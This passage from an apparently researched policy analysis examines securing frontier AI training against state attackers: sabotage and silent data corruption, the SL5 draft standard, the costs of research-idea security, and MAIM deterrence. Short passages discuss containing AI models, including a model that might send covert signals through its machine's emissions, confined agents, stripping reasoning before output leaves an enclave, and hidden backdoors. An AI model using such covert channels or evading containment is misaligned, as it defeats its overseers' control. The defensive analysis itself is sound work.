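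Another defence is to repeat part of the training on a separate system and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the cost, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, an attacker has corrupted 1,000 of them, and the company repeats 1 percent of the run. It will almost certainly repeat at least one corrupted step (the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If the attacker has corrupted only 10 steps, the chance is about 10 percent. The comparison works only if repeating an uncorrupted step gives exactly the same result, which takes special software. The company also has to save the model's state before each step it repeats, and it needs a second cluster large enough to run the model.

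The last of the three is to put the building's power and cooling controls on their own network, so that a hacker who gets into an office computer can't reach the pumps. Stuxnet crossed this kind of gap, so the company also has to control what its technicians and suppliers plug in.

The threat from ordinary criminals gives a company little reason to buy these three defences. Banerjee and Aarne don't count criminals among the most likely attackers on a model's integrity, because ransomware and theft pay better. Most of the cost of these defences is therefore attributable to the threat from states, although a company might repeat some runs anyway to catch faulty chips.

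### Why slight damage is harder to catch than a crash

A crash stops the training job, so the company finds out quickly, but slight damage lets training continue, with each new step building on the wrong numbers. Faulty chips can cause such damage by accident when they give a wrong answer without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated this could affect its training every week or two.

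Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied machines that a cloud company had taken out of service for giving wrong results. The researchers made training exactly repeatable, so any difference from a healthy machine had to come from the fault. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but the models still ended up with different weights, and the loss sometimes jumped suddenly.

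Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into two small models of 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1 percent of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in one part of the model and flipped four random bits in each. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model uses hardly affected the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss, which faded as training went on. An alarm triggered by sudden jumps could therefore miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

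Some defences against accidental errors take fairly little extra computation. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) checks for suspicious changes to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. Xia and colleagues run the most sensitive calculations twice and compare the answers. They also compare each machine with the others working on the same step. Together with a protection for the other half of each training step, these checks slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

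These methods work because random faults rarely affect the same calculation twice, or many machines at once. A saboteur who has changed the program can make every machine give the same wrong answer every time, in which case comparing the answers won't reveal the error.

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a program from 2005 that worked this way. The program, at least five years older than Stuxnet, altered engineering and physics software as the computer loaded it, so that precise calculations came out slightly wrong. Checking a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the error, so the program copied itself to other computers on the same network, where it would produce the same wrong answer.

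The most likely targets of the fast16 malware were programs for simulating crashes, buildings and water. One of them, LS-DYNA, appears in public reports about Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran (Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*). SentinelLABS couldn't identify all the programs it targeted, so we don't know how much harm it did. But its design suggests that a company should repeat its training runs on a system with separate accounts, a separate network and, preferably, independently built software.

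### Whether sabotage can quietly ruin a training run

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hackers could "quietly degrade the training process" so that the finished model is disappointing. Results can vary between runs of the same training and are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a poor result needn't look like an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that developers track a model's performance closely during training. In this view, they would probably notice the interference long before the end and could return to the last good checkpoint, so sabotage would delay the project but not stop it.

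How much time a developer loses to sabotage depends on how soon it notices and which checkpoints still exist. Suppose an attacker starts to corrupt a 90-day training run on day 20. If the developer notices within an hour, it loses a few hours. If it notices on day 80 and still has a clean checkpoint from day 20, it loses 60 days. If it has deleted its old checkpoints to save space, it has to start again and loses all 80 days.

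A developer needs to know how a training run should have gone to notice slight damage. When Xia and colleagues repeated the same short stretch of training without adding errors, the final losses were within 0.0005 of each other. Natural variation would hide little damage from a comparison that precise. But a company can rarely afford a clean repeat of its largest run and has to rely on less exact forecasts from smaller models, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the attacker has some cover.

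Going back to a checkpoint restores only the weights. If the attacker changed the code, the data or the firmware, the resumed run will go wrong in the same way until someone finds the cause. Finding it may take longer than repeating the lost work.

Sabotage that sets a project back by months should show up in ordinary tests, and damage too small to notice usually won't do the developer much harm. An attacker might avoid detection by weakening an ability that the developer rarely tests. Backdoors can also stay hidden, because they don't have to make the model any worse at its normal work.

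MIRI points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips may be harder to disable all at once, since they can vary in type and belong to different operators. In war games about AI, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. MIRI admits that the sample is small and the results partly reflect the organisers' assumptions.

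On balance, MIRI's reply seems right for a company that monitors its runs closely and keeps old checkpoints where an attacker can't reach them. An attacker could still set such a company back weeks or months, especially by attacking several times, but would find it much harder to ruin the final model without anyone noticing.

### Conflicts between secrecy and recovery

Old checkpoints help a company recover from sabotage, but each one is another file that a thief can take. If a company saves an 8-terabyte model once a day for 90 days and keeps every copy, it has 720 terabytes of checkpoints. The early ones are less useful to a thief because the model is still poor, but the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND advise keeping only a few central copies of the weights. This conflicts with good practice for recovery, which is to keep copies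 in several places, some of them offline.

Encrypting the backups reduces the conflict, because a thief then needs the key as well. But the backups are useless if a saboteur destroys the only key, so the company also needs copies of the key, which are small and easy to lock away. The company could also keep several copies of the code, the data and the checksums but only two or three of the weights. It could then rebuild a lost model by paying to train it again.

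An air gap keeps most intruders out but makes it slower to fix flaws. Under the SL5 draft, all code has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run on the machines that hold the weights, so a software update that takes an ordinary company two days could take much longer. Attackers on the internet can't reach the unfixed flaw directly, which makes the delay less dangerous than on a connected network, but an insider or a worm on a USB stick could still exploit it. The same checks could also delay an emergency repair during an attack.

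Some protections against theft could help a saboteur. The SL5 draft allows chips to erase their secrets when they detect tampering, so an attacker who can set off the detector may be able to stop the machine. The draft also includes encryption devices on the links between sites. These devices "fail closed", so the link goes down when one breaks. This keeps unencrypted data from leaking, but anyone who can break the device can cut the connection. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices among their open questions.

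### Building rules for theft and for sabotage

Defending against sabotage can also change how a company has to build its data centres. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. In their draft, they select different rules for a company that fears only the theft of weights and keys than for one that also fears sabotage, misbehaving AI models and the theft of research ideas.

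The draft doesn't list which rules belong to which selection, and it groups sabotage with two other threats. We therefore can't use it to work out how much protection against sabotage alone would add to the cost of a building. Soundproof walls, for example, stop a spy from overhearing researchers but don't protect a cooling pump from hackers.

The rules in ICD 705 are also mainly about keeping secrets. The draft requires special equipment on the power supply to stop a spy from learning something by measuring the current, but this equipment doesn't keep the power on during an attack. The draft still leaves open how far to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share. A company that starts building before this is settled may either pay for isolation it turns out not to need or have to rebuild its power and cooling systems later.

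## What protection against states adds, and what it costs

The SL5 draft standard is a convenient measure of the gap between ordinary security and protection against states, because it adds to an existing catalogue of security controls. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes the catalogue, which federal agencies and many contractors follow. Thiergart and colleagues took entries from it and wrote under each one what SL5 would require in addition. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

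### Counting the additions

The draft has 43 of these entries. The table below classes an entry as a stronger version of ordinary practice if a careful software company or commercial data centre already does something similar, and as new if not. These are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move five or six entries either way.

| Subject | Stronger versions of ordinary practice | New | Main requirements |
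|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and two-person rules | 6 | 0 | Five tiers of vetting, two people present in secure rooms |
| Suppliers and parts | 8 | 2 | Checks on suppliers' suppliers, X-ray inspection of parts |
| Incoming data | 2 | 3 | Quarantine and screening for poisoned data |
| Approved software and entrances | 2 | 0 | Only signed code near the weights, double-door entrances |
| Network isolation | 0 | 4 | Air gap, sealed enclaves, a hardware cap on outgoing data |
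| Links between sites and between chips | 2 | 2 | Two encryption devices in a row, alarmed cable conduits |
| Stray signals and wireless devices | 0 | 2 | Shielding, no wireless equipment or cameras |
| AI chips | 2 | 8 | Chips that keep their memory closed to the host computer |
| Total | 22 | 21 | |

About half the entries build on things ordinary companies do, but this doesn't mean that half the cost of SL5 is routine. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. A full standard would also include many familiar controls, such as logging and software updates, so the share of new entries would probably fall. But the catalogue has no equivalent for the rules on building secure rooms, so the count of 43 leaves out some of the most expensive additions.

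The entries also differ greatly in cost. The ten on suppliers and parts mainly refer the company to guidance that NIST has already published, while a single entry requires the air gap. The six on staff all count as stronger versions of ordinary practice, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold secret information. A company near SL3 has probably not met those rules, so its gap is wider than the draft suggests. A cloud provider that holds secret data for the Defense Department has already paid to close part of the gap.

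### The air gap and the enclaves inside it

The draft requires all work on the protected models to take place on a network with no outside connection. The network can cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Cables that carry traffic from the machines with the weights out of a secure area also need hardened, alarmed conduits. This is stricter than the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

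An air gap also prevents the company from selling the protected model over the internet. The company could still use it for its own research and sell less capable models that run elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. In an earlier talk (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve customers at all at SL5. A developer that earns most of its money from its best model could well lose more in sales than it spends on the equipment.

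The machines that can read the weights are in sealed enclaves within this network, and each enclave is within a single building. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Small outputs can leave an enclave through hardware that limits the flow of data, but anything larger has to travel on encrypted storage devices. This may make it impossible to train one model across several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the buildings could exchange updates on these devices once a day, which would differ greatly from how companies train models now.

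Researchers also lose some conveniences. They can't write and test code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must be tested and signed before it runs there. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the air-gapped network. AI agents may run code there that nobody has fully reviewed, but only on confined machines without direct access to the weights. To limit outgoing data, the company might also have to remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

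### Shielded buildings

Every room with access to the protected network needs soundproofing, sealed openings for air and power, and continuous walls, floor and ceiling. It can't have windows unless safety rules require them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices or hold video calls. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores the protected material.

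The draft requires shielding around the room, and shielded racks for machines that process protected models, to keep spies from reading the computers' stray signals. The racks have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced AI model might also send messages by varying its machine's emissions, so the shielding has some use against the company's own models. They have not decided whether a less demanding specification would be enough.

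Ordinary data centres have little protection against stray signals, so nearly all of its cost is an added cost of defending against states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that current standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified settings. NIST has since drafted its own guidance for AI data centres. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes that guidance as basic recommendations.

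### Chips that don't trust their host

SL5 requires a stricter form of confidential computing. An AI chip normally works under the control of a host computer, which loads programs onto it and can read its memory. At SL5 the chip must control access to its own memory. It decrypts incoming data only after blocking the host's access, and encrypts the results before restoring that access.

The chip also needs a secret key, built in at the factory, which other chips use to check that it is genuine before they exchange data with it. The chip runs only code with an approved signature, encrypts its traffic with neighbouring chips, and resists attempts to open it and read the data inside.

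Current products offer only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial makers don't design their protections to withstand physical attack. Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the host might leak the weights by running several approved operations in an unusual order. One research design has the chip check that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company could allow only larger blocks of operations that it has checked as a whole. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it might make the company's software more complex.

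A company can't add most of these features to chips it already owns. It has to persuade the manufacturer years in advance, before the design goes to the factory. If the manufacturer includes them in its standard products, all its customers share the design cost, so the extra cost per chip might be small. Part of that cost might also count as ordinary security spending if banks and hospitals want the same features.

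### Vetting staff and suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by their access to protected models, from ordinary company access up to the few custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances. In the top two tiers, the company also interviews the person and their references. The restrictions grow with each tier:

- People in the third tier have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
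- Those in the fourth tell the company when they travel.
- Those in the fifth accept limits on what they do after leaving.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. This is less frequent than the six-monthly screening RAND suggested for people with access to weights at SL3, but the draft adds continuous monitoring that grows more intensive with each tier.

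Two people have to approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one must be a top-tier custodian. A similar rule for secure rooms could have much larger consequences. Only people in the top tier may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. Every access point to the protected network is inside such a room, so, taken literally, the rule requires a fourth-tier researcher to have a top-tier escort all day. A company would have to vet most of its researchers as custodians or pay custodians to escort them. A later version may well relax this rule, since the current draft is only version 0.1.

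The company has to keep a list of its direct suppliers, assess them continuously and pass its requirements down to their subcontractors. It also has to X-ray important parts and test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. Most large companies already check their direct suppliers, but few examine the inside of the parts they receive.

### What companies may need from government

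Thiergart and colleagues give several examples of things that the US government has and private companies usually can't get:

- **Staff vetting.** Private investigators can't see everything that a government can. Companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.
- **Encryption devices.** The NSA certifies a stronger class of device for the government and its contractors.
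- **Trusted chip factories.** A Defense Department programme approves manufacturers for sensitive parts, but a company needs a government contract to use it.
- **Approval of buildings.** The draft lets a company's own security chief certify a secure room, but leaves open whether this is as good as government approval.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national programme, adds others. The government has anti-tampering technology that it has sometimes been unwilling to share. It could also test a company's defences with unpublished software flaws and physical break-ins, in ways commercial testers can't match. Nevo suggests that thorough vetting may need exceptions to employment law, for which the nuclear industry provides a precedent.

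But government help with vetting may not suit AI companies. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that clearances take too long for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff aren't US citizens. If a company had to replace those people to get government vetting, it could lose more than it gained. The draft proposes its own tiers partly for this reason, but it has no established way of screening foreign staff to an equivalent standard. It also doesn't settle how much employee monitoring the law would allow in California and Illinois.

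Other experts see a similar need for joint effort. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities by importance. They put confidential computing fourth, partnerships between government and AI companies sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper also calls for public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that such partnerships could bring the firm business. The partnership ranking therefore calls for more caution than the two hardware rankings.

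If the government vets a company's staff or funds its buildings, the company's added cost falls, but taxpayers pay instead. An estimate of the cost of defence against states should therefore include both company and public spending.

### Protecting research ideas as well as weights

The SL5 draft also covers the research ideas behind a model, which RAND's 2024 report on weights left out. In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal what they call algorithmic insights, such as a new training method. Six were new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of an employee in conversation. The study defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the 2024 report's five classes of attacker.

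Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights because they can be very small. In Dean's forecast, stealing research secrets means taking about a kilobyte a month, compared with two terabytes for weights. A cap on outgoing data is useless against a thief who can memorise the secret. The main defence is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it.

Each insight level applies to a company that already has suitable protection for its weights. The table covers only what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to the earlier report.

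| Level | Added measures | Examples | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | 4 | Software that watches important devices for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | 18 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| ISL3 | 37 | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | 39 | Remote work only from approved places, strict travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere | Changes how the organisation works |
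| ISL5 | 10 | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment | Severe |

The first two levels largely extend controls that companies already use, and a company could meet the third without becoming a very different kind of organisation. The fifth level adds only ten measures, but they would change researchers' lives more than the 59 measures in the first three levels put together. The last rule may be especially damaging, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

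Routine security also matters more for protecting ideas than one might expect. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44 methods, such as finding exposed passwords or getting information from former employees. These methods work mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a company should correct those mistakes before it builds shielded rooms.

The experts agreed about the lower security levels, but those from ordinary cybersecurity often questioned whether advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its price. Most of those from intelligence services considered it essential. The experts disagreed less about how much the strictest measures would hurt productivity than about whether the security was worth it.

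A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its ideas at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting weights at SL4 and ideas at ISL2, which would avoid most of the restrictions on travel and remote work. This could be sensible for ideas that rivals are likely to discover soon anyway. But if the aim is to stop a state from building an equally good model itself, protecting only the weights this strongly would leave a gap, because the state could steal the ideas more easily.

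### Money

The SL5 draft gives no prices. Nevo proposes SL5 facilities that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories, and estimates that full-scale ones would need "tens of billions" in funding. This figure covers entire data centres, including the computing capacity that an AI company would want anyway. We can't work out how much the security adds, because Nevo doesn't estimate what ordinary data centres with the same chips would cost.

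The industry can at least afford spending on this scale. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that American data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI. It also says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can only be built in from the start. A company that builds ordinary data centres now and needs SL5 in three years could therefore have to pay to rebuild some of them.

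As a cheaper first step, Nevo also proposes small pilot facilities that would run models but not train the largest ones. Engineers could test individual SL5 measures there, and the facilities could house a model found to be dangerous only after training. This would protect the finished weights, but not the training run that produced them.

Staff are the other large expense. RAND's suggested minimum for SL3 works out at 200 security staff for a company with 4,000 employees and two dozen for a company with 30, which would nearly double the smaller company's payroll. SL5 would need more staff, since the company also has to vet people, escort visitors, screen incoming data and guard the buildings.

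RAND's numbers are recommendations, not a record of what companies do. The actual share of a company's staff who work on security would be better evidence of its current spending, but it wouldn't show how much defence against states costs, because many of those staff also deal with criminals and outages.

The cost of hardware that protects the weights is the hardest to estimate, because much of that hardware doesn't exist yet. By April 2026, Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" research projects to find much stronger security, having recognised that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target the company. Early spending on such work goes mostly to research that may fail, so the prices of finished products would understate the cost.

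### Time

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Preparing takes years and money, because a company has to order suitable chips, construct secure buildings and set up a vetting programme. Most of the disruption to research begins only when the company switches SL5 on and moves its models and researchers into the secure environment.

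Nevo makes a similar distinction, and argues that preparing doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This seems right for buildings and chips, though preparing still takes up the time of scarce engineers. As an invented example, suppose preparing costs $2 billion, switching to SL5 later would cost another $5 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that the company ever needs to switch. The expected cost of preparing first is 2 + 0.3 × 5 = $3.5 billion, half of the $7 billion for adopting SL5 straight away. A company unsure of the threat might therefore prefer to prepare first.

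Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, and such systems are what SL5 should mainly protect. Even if the task force succeeds, the protection may arrive no earlier than the models that need it. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that this is likely unless something changes.

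Recent progress isn't very encouraging either. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Security reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two assessments used different methods, but they suggest that security improved by at most about one level in a year and a half, and the remaining two levels are harder.

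Dean is more optimistic, forecasting that it would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. But the forecast assumes that the government makes this a top priority and that AI systems are already better than any human at cybersecurity. It also comes from a fictional scenario, so it is weak evidence of how long a company would need today. In a poll that Dean used, ten participants put the chance that a data centre the size of OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5 percent on average.

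### Lost research speed

The slowdown in research may be the largest drawback, and it is the least certain. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) recounts a comment from someone at an AI company of about 30 people, who might have had to take the entire team off its research to adopt advanced security. Painter is policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The comment is one anecdote about a small company, and a large developer could give the task to specialists.

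In a large company, the slowdown would come more from the daily restrictions. Thiergart said that dividing information as extremely as secret government programmes usually do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft takes account of both objections by allowing secure offices in cities and letting researchers experiment outside the enclaves. But it keeps the ban on interactive coding near the weights, the escorts and the slow transfers between buildings.

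Neither Painter nor Thiergart puts a percentage on the slowdown, but we can roughly estimate the effect of a given percentage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A company whose research runs 10 percent slower for a year falls 1.2 months behind, and needs 2^(1.2/8) ≈ 1.11 times as much computing power, or 11 percent more, to make up for it. If the slowdown is 30 percent, the company falls 3.6 months behind and needs about 37 percent more. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the extra spending would be between $1 billion and $4 billion a year, and the total would soon match the cost of a building.

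The calculation assumes that progress continues at the old rate and that a company can always buy more chips. It also leaves out competition. The 30 percent slowdown would almost eliminate a four-month lead over a foreign rival, unless the rival had to accept similar restrictions.

Automation could reduce this loss of speed. Many of the strictest rules apply to human researchers, who need vetting, escorts and somewhere to live. AI agents that already run inside the air-gapped network need none of these. If they do most of the research, a company can give fewer people access without slowing down as much. Dean's scenario relies on this, with the number of people who know the main secrets falling from 2,000 to 100 within a year. The agents would still have to wait for data and software to be screened, and they would bring their own security risks.

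Investigating a possible break-in also becomes more expensive, because an AI cluster earns nothing while it is off. This lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's analysis. Defending against a state probably means more interruptions, since the security team has to follow up weaker signs of a break-in.

### What specialists expected

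In November 2024, 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley answered a poll about SL5, which Dean published. They gave their views on two statements about adopting it:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company will successfully adopt SL5 for its weights voluntarily, without legal pressure and US government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a leading AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

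The sample was only 27 people. Even if they had been randomly selected specialists, the margin of error would be about 18 or 19 percentage points either way, so we couldn't be confident that a majority of specialists held either view. They had also chosen to attend a security workshop, and they answered before the draft standard existed.

The first result fits the other evidence fairly well, since companies have mostly bought the security that protects their own business, and several parts of SL5 depend on the government. But the statement combines legal pressure with practical help, so we can't tell which the respondents thought more important. A company that wanted SL5 but couldn't get its staff properly vetted would need a different policy from one that could afford SL5 but preferred to spend the money on research.

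The $100 billion in the second statement is a hypothetical budget, not an estimate of what SL5 costs. Someone who disagreed with the statement might expect the project to take one year or ten. Still, the answers suggest that more money can't replace time spent on preparation. This is consistent with the task force's plan, which also aims for six months but counts them only from when the company has its buildings, chips and vetting programme in place.

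## What deterrence by threat of sabotage asks of the defender

A country that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to leave its AI projects open to sabotage by rival states. It would therefore avoid some of the SL5 defences that a country worried about spies would adopt.

### Why states would sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues start from what rivals would fear if one state were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. If the state kept control of the AI, it might design weapons that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, rivals would have good reason to stop the project, and they couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use.

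The danger to rivals is greatest if a state starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then become too large to close. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give several reasons to think sabotage would work: leading data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, security at most AI labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

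A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, once a rival's AI project looks dangerous enough. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who carried out the sabotage.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has reviewed the debate. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

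| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one person's guesses, and China and the United States could swap roles. If the guesses are roughly right, MAIM is likely enough that a defender should plan for it, though it is not the default that Hendrycks and colleagues take it to be.

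### What the defender would leave open

MAIM's supporters want states to escalate in steps, so that a rival has chances to back down before the worst happens. Different defences work against different steps. Some of the examples come from Delaney, and which defences match which steps is a judgement.

| Step | Example | Defences that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading research plans and test results | Staff vetting, secrecy between teams, an air gap |
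| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, or hiring local criminals to cut a fibre-optic cable | An air gap, repeated runs, spare connections |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling | Isolated building controls |
| Physical attack | A missile strike on a data centre or its power supply | Underground or scattered sites, air defence |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on things unconnected with AI | None that an AI company can buy |

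Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation". They don't say which measures would count, though nobody proposes that companies give up passwords or backups. The clearest case is a large underground data centre. In an online comment on an article by critics of MAIM, one supporter suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any rival project that tried to build one.

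When releasing the 2025 paper, Hendrycks described SL5 network security as a daunting task and arguably much less crucial than security against insiders and non-state attackers, which would take SL3 or SL4. Security has to keep terrorists out because nobody can reliably deter them the way states can deter each other. Hendrycks also thought that protecting secrets from superpowers would make the United States lose much of its competitiveness.

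An intelligence service's standard operations can still succeed against SL3, while those that can succeed against SL4 are mainly top-priority ones. A state that feared for its survival would presumably give sabotage that priority, so MAIM's threat of sabotage could survive SL4. Spying might fare worse, since a rival has to watch many projects for years to find out which of them, if any, is worth sabotaging.

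### Closed to criminals but open to states

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), deterrence therefore requires security strong enough to keep AI capabilities from spreading to criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and would prefer an international halt to advanced AI development, present this requirement as a question for research and don't claim that anyone can meet it.

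A company could meet some of MAIM's requirements by choosing its defences carefully. Capping outgoing data and encrypting data in use both suit MAIM, because they hinder thieves far more than saboteurs. But a company can't weaken its login security, permissions or monitoring for foreign states without also helping criminals, so a state has to be more skilled than criminals to get past these defences.

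It is unclear how long that advantage in skill will last. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) credits Anthropic's Mythos model with hacking at the level of a nation-state by March 2026. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Both articles come from campaigners against superintelligence, and criminals don't automatically gain a model's abilities, since developers can restrict who uses it. But if gangs do get such tools, companies will have to respond, and their response will affect states as well.

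In an invented example of how this could happen, 20 gangs try to steal a model's weights each year and a rival state makes five attempts at sabotage. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Case | Each gang's chance | At least one of 20 gangs succeeds | State's chance per attempt | At least one of five state attempts succeeds |
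|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 18% | 30% | 83% |
| AI helps only the gangs | 5% | 64% | 30% | 83% |
| The company then cuts every attacker's chance to a fifth | 1% | 18% | 6% | 27% |
| The same, but AI had also doubled the state's chance | 1% | 18% | 12% | 47% |

The company ends up no safer from gangs than at the start, yet the state's threat is much weaker. Real defences wouldn't reduce every attacker's chance of success by the same factor, and a state has methods that gangs lack, such as planting an employee. Repeated sabotage may weaken the threat further. Barnett and Scher point out that each attack uses up a method that the defender can then block, so the state could eventually run out of methods.

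A developer that is open to sabotage also tends to be open to theft, because a spy who can change a training run may be able to read the model's weights. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to. Theft could remove the reason for sabotage, because a state with a copy of the leading model is no longer far behind, and some supporters of MAIM accept theft as a kind of sabotage for this reason. But a state that steals a model also has to guard its copy, and criminals could take the weights from whichever country guards them worst. Delaney also notes that China might have too few chips to keep up even with the same model.

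Companies also have to contain their own models. OpenAI decided to cut its most advanced training off from the internet for reasons unrelated to rival states, but this might also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to monitor that training.

States could replace some of this openness with agreements. Barnett and Scher mention the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. A similar agreement could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Another precedent is the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. If inspectors could see what a project was doing, spies wouldn't need to break into its network, and the company could make that network very secure.

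The remaining threat would then be mostly physical. Delaney advises people who favour MAIM not to pursue SL5, partly because effective cyberattacks make missile strikes less likely. A company that closes its networks completely could therefore leave a worried rival with only more dangerous options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

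### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

If sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI expects, it may not deter a state that believes it is competing for permanent dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND made the related objection that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try.

We can put this more precisely. Let V be the value of success to the racing state, C the cost of the attempt, and p the chance that rivals stop it. The attempt is worthwhile if

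(1 − p) · V > C

so the threat deters only if p is at least 1 − C/V. If success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 5, rivals need at least a 95 percent chance of stopping it. They could manage with less if the state dislikes risk, or if they also threaten to punish it. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on things unconnected with AI, which is more likely to lead to war.

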